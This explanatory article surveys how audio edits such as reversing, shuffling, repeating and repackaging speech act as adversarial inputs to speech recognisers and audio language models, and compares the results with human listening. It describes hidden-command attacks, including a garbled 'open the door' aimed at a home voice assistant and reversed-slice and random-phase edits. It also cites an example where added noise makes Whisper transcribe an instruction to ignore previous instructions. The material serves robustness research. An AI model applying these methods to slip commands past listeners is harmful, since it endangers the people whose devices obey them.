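# Audio edits as adversarial inputs: how cutting, joining and repeating sound changes what speech models output, compared with attacks on images and text

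## How speech models read sound, and what an audio edit changes

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Dictation software, automatic subtitles and voice assistants all depend on one. A spoofing detector scores how likely the voice in a recording is to be genuine rather than synthetic, and an audio language model takes in sound and answers in text or speech. All three kinds of model can make mistakes on recordings that a person understands easily. An adversarial input is a recording that someone has prepared to cause such a mistake.

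Many adversarial recordings contain adversarial noise, a small signal that an attacker computes against a model and adds to the sound. An audio edit is a simpler operation on the recording itself, such as cutting it into slices, reversing or reordering the slices, fading one into the next, repeating one several times, or changing the speed or pitch. Ordinary audio software does all of this. How much an edit affects a model depends on what remains of the recording after the first few processing steps, which discard much of it.

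### From samples to a spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that measure air pressure at successive instants. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples a second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, the range that contains most of the content of speech. A single sample carries almost no information about the words, so the model works with frames, which are overlapping windows of about 20 to 25 milliseconds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the recogniser Whisper, which uses 25 ms frames and starts a new one every 10 ms. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one, so every sample falls into two or three frames, except near the ends of the recording.

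*Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) writes out what happens to each frame. The software multiplies the 400 samples by a window function and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the frame as a sum of pure tones. Each tone has a strength and a phase, the phase being its position in its cycle at the start of the frame. For a 400-sample frame the tones lie 40 Hz apart. The software keeps the strengths, which together form the magnitude spectrum, pools them into a smaller number of bands and takes the logarithm:

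$$S(m,\tau)=\log\sum_f M_m(f)\,|X(f,\tau)|$$

Here $X(f,\tau)$ is the Fourier transform of frame $\tau$ at frequency $f$, the vertical bars drop the phase, and $M_m$ is the $m$-th in a set of overlapping triangular filters. The filters follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies by how far apart they sound to a person, so they get wider as frequency rises. Early versions of Whisper use 80 bands and later ones use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025). The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with 100 columns for every second of sound. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, or 3,000 columns, and its first layers halve that number, so each remaining position represents 20 ms.

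Many different recordings end up with nearly the same grid, because the steps after the Fourier transform discard the phase and then pool neighbouring tones. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) builds a family of attacks on this fact. The paper attributes the loss to the Fourier transform itself, which it describes as many-to-one, though strictly speaking the transform is reversible. An attacker also has less freedom than a single frame suggests. Consecutive frames share 240 of their 400 samples, so a change that leaves one frame's magnitude spectrum intact will often alter the next frame's.

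Not every model starts from a spectrogram. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) tested four recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0, which takes the raw waveform. That model has no fixed step that removes phase, although it may still have learned to make little use of phase.

### From the spectrogram to text

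Speech recognisers use different methods to turn a sequence of frames into a sequence of words, and the method strongly affects how they fail.

One method attaches a label to every time step. Its name is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, and Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains it with small examples. At each step the model outputs probabilities over the letters of the alphabet plus a blank. To read off the text, the software merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. Six steps labelled c, c, a, blank, t, t give "cat". The blank also keeps double letters apart: without one between the two l's, "hello" would collapse to "helo". Many labellings yield the same text, so the probability of a text $Y$ given the audio $X$ is a sum over all labellings $A$ that collapse to it:

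$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_{A}\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(a_t\mid X)$$

The product means that, given the audio, the label at each step does not depend on the labels at the others. Hannun gives the example of a clip of someone saying "triple A", which can also be correctly transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should almost certainly be another "A", but CTC cannot represent that dependence. However, CTC's labelling only moves forward through the recording, and its text can never have more symbols than there are time steps. Both properties limit the damage from strange audio, so half a second of odd sound will tend to make a CTC model produce wrong letters for about half a second.

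An encoder-decoder works differently. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors $h$, and its decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the rule for Whisper, which belongs to this type:

$$p_i=P(y_i\mid y_{<i},\,h,\,c)$$

The next token $y_i$ depends on the tokens already written, $y_{<i}$, on the encoded sound, and on a few prompt tokens $c$ that set the task and language. The decoder stops when it outputs a special end token. Apart from that token and a cap on length, nothing ties the amount of text to the amount of sound. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for every later token. The failures that Radford and colleagues list are of this kind: repeat loops, missing words at the start or end of a segment, and hallucinated transcripts,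 meaning text that corresponds to nothing in the recording.

In an early experiment with audio edits, *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues trained encoder-decoders to recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, on recordings mostly under five seconds long. For each symbol it outputs, such a model computes attention weights that determine how much each encoded frame contributes. The baseline model had a respectable 18.7% phoneme error rate on the ordinary test set. The researchers then made long recordings by joining up to 15 copies of one utterance, or up to 15 different utterances, with cross-fades and 0.05 s of silence at the joins. They fed the model the correct phonemes and recorded where its attention weights fell. The weights followed the speech for about 40 phonemes, jumped to the end of the recording and then cycled over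 the last ten phonemes. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to track its absolute position in a recording, but only up to the lengths in its training data.

As a remedy, Chorowski and colleagues fed the previous step's attention weights into the calculation of the next ones, which lowered the error rate on the long recordings to about 20%. Later encoder-decoders still had problems. *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition* (2019) found that an attention model trained on short utterances deleted many words on long ones, and Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio, still got stuck in repeat loops in 2022. A CTC model cannot make the jump that Chorowski and colleagues saw, because it labels the audio in order and cannot skip ahead and come back.

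The transducer is a design between CTC and the encoder-decoder. *CR-CTC* (2024) describes it as extending CTC with a second network so that each label depends on earlier ones. Audio language models are closer to encoder-decoders, since they also generate their answers token by token, and they can also get stuck in loops or invent text. Adolfi and colleagues tested three recognisers trained with CTC and one encoder-decoder.

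### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate. Software lines up the model's transcript with a correct reference and counts substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$, inserted words $I$ and correct words $C$:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{S+D+C}$$

Word error rate is the number of errors in the transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. Inserted words count as errors but not as spoken words, so the rate can exceed 100%. For example, if someone says "close the kitchen window" and the model writes "close a kitchen window" followed by "window" five more times, the transcript has one substitution and five insertions. That is six errors for four spoken words, or 150%.

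Word error rate has two limitations as a measure of an edit's effect. First, as Radford and colleagues point out, it counts harmless differences of format, such as "you're" against "you are", as errors. On several datasets, standardising the text before scoring lowered their error rates by up to 50%. A rate for edited speech therefore means little without a rate for the unedited speech under the same scoring rules. Second, very different outputs can have the same score. An empty transcript scores 100%, and so does a fluent sentence of the right length in which every word is wrong. The wrong sentence could do more harm, because a program that receives it might act on it.

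### The edits, in formulas

Let $x[n]$ be the $n$-th sample of a recording and $L$ the length of a slice in samples. Slicing produces the pieces

$$s_i[n]=x[iL+n],\qquad 0\le n<L.$$

Reversal plays each piece backwards but leaves the pieces in their places, so $r_i[n]=s_i[L-1-n]$. Reordering changes the order of the pieces without altering the sound inside them. Shuffling, as Adolfi and colleagues use the word, is more disruptive because it puts the samples inside a piece into random order.

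Playing a slice backwards changes the phase of each tone in it but not the strength, so its magnitude spectrum stays the same: $|R_i(f)|=|S_i(f)|$. Shuffling does not guarantee this. The equality is exact only for a whole slice, and a model's frames are not aligned with the slices. If the slices are much longer than 25 ms, most frames fall entirely inside one slice and look like frames of normal speech, except that they arrive in reverse order. If the slices are much shorter, a single frame covers many reversed slices, and the frame's magnitude spectrum can change even though that of each slice has not.

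Repetition plays one slice $s$ a number of times $R$ in a row:

$$y[n]=s[n \bmod L],\qquad 0\le n<RL.$$

Speeding up a recording by playing its samples faster also raises its pitch. Adolfi and colleagues changed the duration without changing the pitch by stretching or compressing the sound in its time-frequency representation and then rebuilding the waveform.

All of these edits create joins. At an unfaded cut the last sample of one slice may be 0.3 and the first sample of the next −0.2, a jump that natural speech would hardly ever make within one sixteen-thousandth of a second. A sudden step contains energy at every frequency, which a listener hears as a click and a spectrogram displays as a thin vertical stripe. The cure is a cross-fade, a short overlap in which one slice gets quieter while the next gets louder. Let $a$ run from 0 to 1 across the overlap. The linear form is

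$$y=(1-a)\,x_1+a\,x_2$$

and the equal-power form is

$$y=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi a}{2}\right)x_1+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi a}{2}\right)x_2 .$$

Which of them keeps the loudness steady depends on how alike the two sounds are. Fink, Holters and Zölzer (2016), in *Signal-Matched Power-Complementary Cross-Fading and Dry-Wet Mixing*, work this out for two signals of the same power with correlation $r$. If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the power of the mix relative to either signal is

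$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2r\,w_1w_2 .$$

In the middle of a linear fade both weights are 0.5, so the relative power is $(1+r)/2$. This is 1 for identical signals but one half for unrelated ones, an audible dip of 3 decibels. Equal-power weights are both about 0.71 in the middle and give a relative power of $1+r$, which is right for unrelated signals but 3 decibels too loud for identical ones. Sound engineers therefore have a rule of thumb, also given in the Audacity audio editor's help page *crossfade tracks*, to use linear fades for related material and equal-power fades for unrelated material. Fink and colleagues improve on this by measuring the correlation $r$ and dividing both equal-power weights by $\sqrt{1+r\sin(\pi a)}$, which keeps the power constant for any correlation above −1.

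The rule of thumb is hard to apply to speech. A vowel's waveform repeats roughly every 3 to 12 milliseconds, depending on the speaker's pitch, so when an editor loops a slice of it, the overlapping waves may line up, fall out of step or partly cancel. Whether a model is sensitive to any of this has to be tested. Adolfi and colleagues faded their joins to avoid discontinuities and found that the fades made no difference to their results, but their edits disturbed the speech far more than a click does.

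### A join and a repetition, counted out

Two 100 ms slices of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 1,600 samples each. If they are joined with a 10 ms cross-fade, which is 160 samples, the overlap counts only once, so the output has 1,600 + 1,600 − 160 = 3,040 samples, or 190 ms. Counting from 0, the seam occupies samples 1,440 to 1,599. With 400-sample frames starting every 160 samples, 17 whole frames fit into the output, and three of them include part or all of the seam. The frame starting at 1,120 includes the first half, and the frames starting at 1,280 and 1,440 include all of it. If the seam fell elsewhere relative to the frames, the number could be four. A hard cut at sample 1,600, with no overlap, would leave two frames containing sound from both slices.

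So a 10 ms seam reaches into 40 ms or so of what the model receives, and in a 30-second recording it is a very small part of the input. Repetition alters far more. A slice of 0.5 s has 8,000 samples, and eight copies in a row have 64,000, which is 4 seconds and 398 whole frames. Because 8,000 is exactly 50 times 160, the frames fall at the same points in every copy, and the spectrogram repeats perfectly every 50 columns. Of the 398 frames only 50 are distinct: 48 that lie inside the slice and two that straddle a join. A slice length that is not a multiple of 10 ms would break this exact periodicity, since the frames would then start at slightly different points in each copy. (With 10 ms cross-fades at the seven joins, the total drops to 62,880 samples and 391 frames.)

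When a recording repeats a sound eight times, a CTC model labels the eight copies in turn. Repetition may be harder for an encoder-decoder model to handle. Chorowski and colleagues note that attention based only on content gives identical encoded frames the same weight, wherever they occur in the recording. Because the copies sound the same, the model can tell the third from the fourth only by using the encoder's output, which includes some information about context and position.

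### What makes an edit adversarial

Changing a model's output is easy if anything goes. One can replace the recording with a different one, and the model will correctly write something else. An adversarial input needs a fixed point against which the new output counts as wrong, and for speech that fixed point is normally a human listener. Write $f(x)$ for the model's transcript of a recording and $h(x)$ for what a listener would write down. Most attacks look for an altered recording $x'$ such that

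$$h(x')=h(x)\quad\text{but}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

An adversarial edit can work even when a listener can tell the altered recording from the original. *Producing adversarial audio*, an undated web tutorial, gives an example in which computed noise is added to a recorded warning about exposure to a sound. Whisper transcribes the result as an instruction to ignore previous instructions. The noise is plainly audible, but most people would still write down the original warning.

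Hidden commands reverse the condition. The attacker wants a device to obey speech that bystanders do not recognise as speech, so the model's transcript has to stay the same while people can no longer understand the words. An edit that garbles speech for people but still lets a model transcribe it would fail by the first definition and succeed by this one.

Repetition complicates the first definition because it also changes what a listener hears. If a recording contains the word "stop" eight times, the correct transcript has it eight times, and a model that writes it once or eighty times has made an error. Any error rate for looped speech therefore depends on the reference transcript the researchers chose. A reference with the original single word would count every accurate transcript as wrong.

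A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its weights, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or, in Abdullah and colleagues' work, general knowledge of signal processing. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong output, and an untargeted attack aims at any wrong output, which is much easier. A universal segment is one piece of sound that changes the output for almost any recording it is attached to, so the attacker can prepare it before the victim speaks. An adversarial input transfers if it works on a model it was not made for, which matters most when the attacker has no access to the target model.

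There are several ways to search for an edit that works. A fixed sweep tries one setting, such as slice length, at a series of values chosen in advance. Adolfi and colleagues tested reversal this way, at 58 slice lengths from 0.125 to 1,200 ms. A grid search tries every combination of chosen values for several settings. Random sampling picks settings at random and keeps the edits that succeed. Binary search repeatedly halves an interval to find the point at which the output changes, assuming it changes only once. Evolutionary search keeps the best of a batch of edits, varies and recombines them, and repeats. A gradient method uses the model's internals to calculate which small change to the input would most increase the probability of the desired output.

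Gradients work better for finding adversarial noise than for finding edits, because a sample's value can change slightly, while a cut has to fall at a whole sample, such as 8,000 or 8,001. There is no gradient to follow between those positions, so finding an edit mostly requires one of the search methods.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on how the attacker searches for edits. Suppose a random edit fools a model 2% of the time and an attacker may try 100 independent edits on each recording. The chance that at least one works is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A study could therefore report the same model, on the same recordings, as 98% robust if it tries one random edit per recording or 13% robust if it tries 100.

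## Slicing, reversing and shuffling speech at every time scale: people and machines compared

Psychologists have cut up recorded speech since the 1950s to find out how much of it a listener needs. Adolfi and colleagues tried the same edits on speech recognisers. They cut each test recording from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, into slices of equal length, edited every slice in the same way, rejoined the slices and counted the word errors. For reversal and shuffling, they used 58 slice lengths, ranging from two audio samples to a short phrase.

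Their four recognisers differ in design. DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which processes a recording frame by frame and retains information from earlier frames. Silero is a stack of convolutions, filters that each cover a short stretch of sound. The other two are wav2vec 2.0, which takes the waveform as input, and fairseq-S2T, the only encoder-decoder. All four were trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings, and all got roughly one word in five wrong on unedited test speech.

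Adolfi and colleagues compared the shape of each machine error curve by eye with a human curve from an older study with different recordings, rather than testing listeners themselves. This kind of comparison can show that people and machines start to fail at about the same slice length, but not whether machines make, say, twice as many errors at that length.

The average error at one slice length also does not show what an attacker could achieve by trying many edits on one recording, though the attacker would have to check that people still understood the most effective version. The sweep is most useful for showing the time scales at which people can still follow edited speech but recognisers cannot.

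### Shuffled samples

Shuffling raised the error rates of all four recognisers steadily as the slices got longer, and at about 2 ms (32 samples) none of them could recognise the speech. People fail at a comparable length, according to the 2017 study by Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast used as the human baseline.

A little arithmetic explains why such short slices are enough. Putting the $N$ samples of a slice in random order preserves their average $\bar x$ and their total energy. It spreads everything else evenly over the spectrum. Averaged over all possible orders, the energy at each frequency $k$ of the slice, apart from zero, is

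$$\mathbb{E}\,|X(k)|^2=\frac{N}{N-1}\sum_{n}\left(x[n]-\bar x\right)^2 .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so the slice has the flat spectrum of noise. In a 2 ms slice the frequencies lie 500 Hz apart, so shuffling flattens nearly everything from about 500 Hz up, including most of the formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish vowels. The rise and fall of loudness survives, but neither people nor machines can recover the words from that alone.

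### Reversed slices

Reversal does much less damage, because a slice played backwards keeps its magnitude spectrum. Saberi and Perrott (1999) made the effect widely known in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*. Their listeners rated speech as almost perfectly intelligible with 50 ms slices reversed, about half as intelligible at 130 ms and unintelligible at 200 ms. This evidence was thin, because it came from seven people giving subjective ratings of a single sentence, as Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017) point out in *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*.

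Ueda and colleagues instead counted the syllables that listeners reported correctly, testing 117 native speakers of American English, German, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Speech stayed almost fully intelligible when the reversed slices were shorter than 45 ms, and intelligibility fell to half at between 66 and 82 ms, depending on the language. Much of this variation came from how fast the speakers talked. Faster speech has more sounds in each slice, so the same reversal does more damage. When corrected for speaking rate, the halfway points for the four languages lay between 63 and 71 ms. This is about half of Saberi and Perrott's figure and a better baseline for judging a machine.

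Even this baseline varies with the listener and the words. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier German study in which non-native listeners scored 14% lower than native ones with 38 ms slices. Listeners also recognise familiar words better than unfamiliar ones after reversal. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* (2025) compared real and invented Japanese words at six slice lengths, using a sensitivity score on which zero means guessing. For slow speech, the score for real words fell from 2.65 at the mildest setting to 2.06 at the most severe. The score for invented words started at 1.56 and was at or below zero from the third setting on. A listener who can follow a reversed sentence might still miss a password or an unusual surname.

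As the reversed slices of speech got longer, the accuracy of the recognisers that Adolfi and colleagues tested fell much as human understanding does. Their human data come from a study by Gotoh and colleagues, in which people understood everything with slices of 5 to 50 ms and still caught part of the speech above 100 ms. This evidence suggests that an attacker gains little by only reversing slices, since the recogniser's errors begin to rise at about the lengths at which people also begin to struggle. Other researchers have looked for lengths at which people stop understanding speech before a recogniser does, as a way to hide commands.

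Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-Time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained separate encoder-decoders on four collections of speech, three English and one Mandarin, and tested each on speech reversed within slices of 5 to 50 ms. On all four, the error rate jumped at 5 ms, fell at 10 and 20 ms, and then rose steadily up to 50 ms. In Mandarin, slices of 10 ms or less led the model to confuse characters that differ in a single sound or tone, while slices of 15 ms or more led it to drop characters.

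Slices of 5 ms may be a weak spot for speech models, if Gotoh and colleagues are right that people understand everything at that length. Ng and Lee wrote that the effect of such short slices on listeners was poorly understood, and left it for future work.

A pure tone shows the physical cause of the peak at 5 ms. A tone of 1,050 Hz completes five and a quarter cycles in 5 ms. If an editor reverses every 5 ms slice, the tone turns upside down at each join. This leaves no energy at 1,050 Hz. About four fifths of it moves to 950 and 1,150 Hz, and the rest lands further out. A 1,000 Hz tone, with exactly five cycles per slice, comes through unchanged. Speech contains many tones, and reversal at 5 ms moves each of them by a different amount, up to 100 Hz. At 50 ms the largest shift is 10 Hz, which is too small to register clearly in a frame whose tones lie 40 Hz apart. John Hershey had argued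 similarly in *Re: Intelligibility of reversed speech, Why?*, a post to a mailing list for hearing researchers, that the best slice is shorter than a speech sound but long enough to keep the formants apart.

Ng and Lee attribute the peak partly to noise from the sudden jumps between slices. Listeners hear these jumps as clicks unless the edges are faded, as Nakajima, Matsuda and colleagues (2018) note in *Temporal Resolution Needed for Auditory Communication*. Yet fading the joins made no difference in the study by Adolfi and colleagues, and the tone example suggests why. A fade removes the click, but the next slice still starts with the tone upside down, so most of the disturbance remains. A spoofing detector may still detect a join that does not affect a recogniser's output.

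Reversing slices much longer than a frame harms recognition because it puts the sounds in reverse order. A syllable such as "ta" now ends with its "t", and a formant that should rise falls instead. The study also tested mosaics, which divide the spectrogram into cells, like a pixelated photograph, and replace the detail in each cell with an average. At the same time scale, both people and recognisers did better with mosaics than with reversed slices, so reversed detail apparently does more harm than missing detail.

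The other edit splits each frequency band into its envelope (the slow changes in loudness) and the fast vibration underneath. Reversing only the envelopes did less harm than reversing the whole waveform. Recognisers did best with envelope slices shorter than about 50 ms and recognised nothing when the slices were longer than about 100 ms.

Reversal is also hard to spot from simple statistics. To describe how unusual each edit makes a recording, Adolfi and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $n$ values $x_i$ with mean $\bar x$ it is

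$$G=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}.$$

The measure is zero if all values are equal and close to one if a single value accounts for nearly the whole total. The researchers calculated it over time and over frequency, in windows of 220 ms. A click is concentrated in time and spread over frequency, a steady tone is the opposite, and natural speech lies between them. Shuffling moves speech towards noise, inserted silence moves it towards clicks, and reversal hardly moves it. A filter that used only these two numbers to reject altered recordings would therefore let reversed speech through.

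### Faster, slower and interrupted speech

People tolerate large changes of speed as long as the pitch stays the same. Brungart and Iyer (2007), in *Time-Compressed Speech Perception with Speech and Noise Maskers*, note that many researchers have at least doubled the speed without significantly reducing intelligibility. Background sound reduces the margin to about 20 or 30%. Adolfi and colleagues tested speech recognisers at 40 speeds, from four times faster to four times slower. The recognisers did best at normal speed and got worse in both directions, more steeply when the speech got faster. Fu, Galvin and Wang (2001) had found the same lopsided curve in people.

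Very fast speech can also exceed a model's maximum output rate. The wav2vec 2.0 model outputs 50 labels a second. If a reader produces 15 letters and spaces a second, playing the recording at four times the speed raises that to 60, so the model cannot output them all even if it identifies every sound.

More recent tests suggest that tolerance of speed changes depends on the model. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) played 15 English sentences at each of several speeds to people and to a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0. Above normal speed, the performance of both declined in a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.998), though not necessarily with equal numbers of errors. Below normal speed, people's performance suffered much less than the recogniser's. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested Whisper on fast synthetic speech. The base and medium versions did worse on it than on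 other kinds of speech, but the larger ones did not.

Slowing speech down can even help a recogniser. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tested Whisper on sentences with easily misheard words. Stretching the whole sentence lowered Whisper's error rate on those words from 21.4% to 16.4%. A subtler timing change, derived from data on human listeners, helped people listening to a second language but barely helped Whisper.

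The recognisers differed in how they handled interruptions, an edit that replaces part of every slice with silence or covers it with noise. The human baseline comes from a 1950 study by Miller and Licklider. People do moderately badly when the gaps are long, because whole words vanish. At intermediate lengths they recover almost completely, because part of every word is still audible between the gaps. They do worst when the gaps are shorter still, and improve slightly at the very shortest. According to Adolfi and colleagues, people follow speech well at slice lengths between about 10 and 100 ms, even though much of the sound is missing.

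The machine tests silenced half of each slice or covered it with noise 9 decibels louder than the speech. With noise, some recognisers got steadily worse as the slices shrank from 1,000 to 100 ms, then improved quickly and did best at 50 ms and below. Slices of around 100 ms could be useful to an attacker targeting these models, since people still understand speech interrupted at that scale.

The wav2vec 2.0 curve was closest to the human one, with both silence and noise. This may be because the model was trained to identify hidden stretches of its own encoded input before it learned to transcribe, a task similar to understanding speech with gaps in it. The study did not test this explanation, and wav2vec 2.0 also differs from the other three models in ways unrelated to training.

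Newer work suggests that filling gaps is now common among recognisers. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) cites an experiment in which wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper both restored speech sounds that noise or silence had replaced. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in continuous noise, in which a large version of Whisper beat native listeners in most conditions and equalled them in pub noise. Neither result shows how Whisper would handle regular gaps at 100 ms.

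### Compressed speech with silences put back

People and machines differed most clearly on repackaged speech. Repackaging speeds speech up without raising its pitch, cuts it into short packets and adds a silence after each one.

Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), in *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, tested whether inserting silences into sped-up speech affects how well people understand it. They used 96 computer-spoken sentences of six to eight words, which were grammatical but had no predictable meaning, so listeners could not guess words from context. At three times the normal speed, listeners got fewer than half the words right. The researchers then cut the fast speech into 40 ms packets and inserted silences of up to 160 ms between them. Errors fell as the silences grew, reached a minimum at 80 ms and then rose again.

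The best setting restores the original timing. A 40 ms packet at triple speed carries speech that originally took 120 ms, and an 80 ms silence makes up the difference, so packets arrive 8.3 times a second. With 20 ms silences they arrive 16.7 times a second, and with 160 ms silences they arrive five times a second.

The regularity of the silences also matters, since errors increased when Ghitza and Greenberg varied their lengths around the same 80 ms average. Other researchers have since replicated the main effect several times. In a later experiment, reported in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech* (2023), people understood 41.9% of speech at 15.6 syllables a second, with individual scores ranging from 12.5% to 84.4%. Adding silences to bring the rate down to 6.1 syllables a second improved their understanding significantly.

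No recogniser showed any such recovery. Adolfi and colleagues combined several speeds and slice lengths with ten ratios of speech to silence, and errors increased as the silences got longer. At double speed, equal amounts of speech and silence restore the original timing, but errors did not dip at that ratio. Adding noise and softening the edges of the packets did not help either. Repackaging therefore comes close to the definition of an adversarial input, because it makes speeded-up speech easier for people to follow and harder for recognisers. An attacker could hardly use it unnoticed, because it sounds chopped up.

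Researchers disagree about why people recover. Ghitza and Greenberg think the auditory system takes in speech in chunks, timed by a brain rhythm of roughly 6 to 12 cycles a second. On this account, speech at triple speed delivers syllables too quickly for that rhythm, and the silences slow the delivery down. A follow-up paper, *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014), describes the silences as extra decoding time for a channel of limited capacity. A competing account, which involves no internal rhythm, holds that listeners rely on landmarks such as the sudden rise in loudness at the start of a syllable, and that the silences restore the usual timing of those landmarks. A third proposal is that the brain analyses sound over short windows of 25 to 50 ms and long ones of 150 to 250 ms at the same time, and that listeners fall back on the long windows when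 compression disrupts the short ones.

People understand speech less well when the silences are irregular. This is evidence against decoding time as the only explanation, because the average time per packet stays the same. It doesn't help us choose between the rhythm and landmark explanations, because irregular silences disturb both rhythm and landmarks. The rhythm explanation also hasn't been fully tested as a working system. *Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* (2025) notes that TEMPO, its authors' model, has never been implemented and run on real speech.

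Adolfi and colleagues point out that all these accounts rely on mechanisms that the four recognisers lack. They conclude that different training or larger models would not solve the problem, and that recognisers may need a new architecture, perhaps with built-in rhythms. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) studies whether brain-like rhythms emerge in a recogniser made of artificial neurons that communicate in pulses, as real neurons do.

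That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Even if people benefit from extra decoding time, there is no reason to expect the same of a machine that has the whole recording at once and no time limit. The recognisers may also have failed because the audiobooks they were trained on contain neither speech at triple speed nor a silence every tenth of a second. Each of these hurt the recognisers separately, so it is not surprising that both together hurt them more. Testing whether the architecture is at fault would require training a recogniser on repackaged speech and checking whether its errors then dip where the original timing returns. Adolfi and colleagues did not do this, although they suggest adding their edits to training data to make recognisers more robust.

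A much larger recogniser could also change the result. The larger versions of Whisper show no particular weakness on fast speech, at least at the speed tested in 2026, so they might have little lost accuracy to recover. They have a separate weakness with silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) checks whether a recogniser invents text during silence.

### Training on reversed speech

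Ng and Lee tried training on one of these edits. They added reversed copies of the training recordings to the originals, using two slice lengths at a time, which tripled the data. For comparison, they also tripled it with a standard method, adding copies played 10% slower and 10% faster. The table gives error rates on unedited test speech, without the separate language model they added in other runs. Errors are wrong speech sounds for TIMIT, wrong characters for Aishell and wrong words for the other two.

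| Test speech | Originals only | With 5 and 10 ms reversals | With 15 and 20 ms reversals | With 45 and 50 ms reversals | With speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (English, read) | 18.1% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 17.3% |
| WSJ (English, read news) | 14.5% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Aishell (Mandarin, read) | 8.0% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Ted-lium2 (English talks) | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |

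Much of the large improvement on WSJ disappears when a language model helps choose the words. The error rate is then 4.5% without reversed speech and between 4.3% and 4.6% with it. Ng and Lee recommend slices of 15 to 30 ms, which gave the most consistent gains. These gains may come less from reversal than from tripling the training data, since ordinary speed changes did about as well or better on every dataset.

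Ng and Lee report how the retrained models did on normal speech but not on reversed speech, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether retraining protects against reversal used as an attack. It probably does to some extent, because recognisers usually improve on the kinds of sound they train on. It is much less certain whether training on 20 ms slices would help against 5 ms slices or against interruptions.

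### Audio language models

There appears to be no published repeat of the full 2022 sweep or its repackaging test on Whisper or an audio language model. The nearest evidence on reversed speech is weak. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) assembled audio puzzles that people find easy, some of which contain speech played backwards. People could make out some of the backward words, while the models failed almost completely. But the same category includes speech with heavy echo, and reversing a whole word is a much harsher edit than reversing it in 20 ms slices. Models have also improved since. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that current audio language models, using the best of several strategies, passed nine earlier audio CAPTCHAs between 45% and 100% of the time.

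Cutting a conversation into pieces several seconds long and shuffling them changes the order of events but leaves nearly every frame intact. A recogniser can still transcribe each piece correctly, but the changed order matters for a model that answers questions about the recording. *Audio-R1* (2026) uses this edit to train audio language models. The model receives three shuffled pieces of one conversation and has to work out their original order from clues such as which reply belongs to which question.

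## Reversed slices that machines transcribe and people find hard to follow

Abdullah and colleagues tried to make hidden commands with simple edits. A device transcribes such commands correctly, but people nearby hear them as noise. In their scenario, an attacker takes over an internet-connected loudspeaker in someone's home and plays a garbled "open the door" to a voice assistant about a foot away. The owner may hear the sound but isn't expecting an attack and can't make out the words.

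Carlini and others had earlier published some hidden commands that took at least 32 hours to prepare and worked only through the loudspeaker used to make them. The edits of 2019 take a fraction of a second and need no knowledge of the model. *ALIF* (2024), a paper on attacks against commercial speech platforms, credits these edits with making hidden commands more practical.

### The four edits

Abdullah and colleagues cut a recording into slices a few milliseconds long and play each slice backwards. They call this time domain inversion.

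Their random-phase edit takes the Fourier transform of each slice, which describes every tone by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The tone's strength is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The edit replaces $a$ and $b$ with random numbers that give the same strength, then rebuilds the waveform. For example, it could replace 3 and 4 with 5 and 0, since both pairs give a strength of 5.

The other two edits make the command harder to hear. One adds loud tones above 8,000 Hz, which many recognisers filter out before they analyse the speech. The other speeds the command up as much as it can while the recogniser still transcribes it correctly. The paper describes this as discarding samples while keeping the same spectrum, which is possible only if the software removes short stretches of sound, because dropping every second sample would double the pitch.

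Reversal was the most successful of the four, and the reason the paper gives for it is easy to check by hand. For a slice of $N$ samples the Fourier transform is

$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

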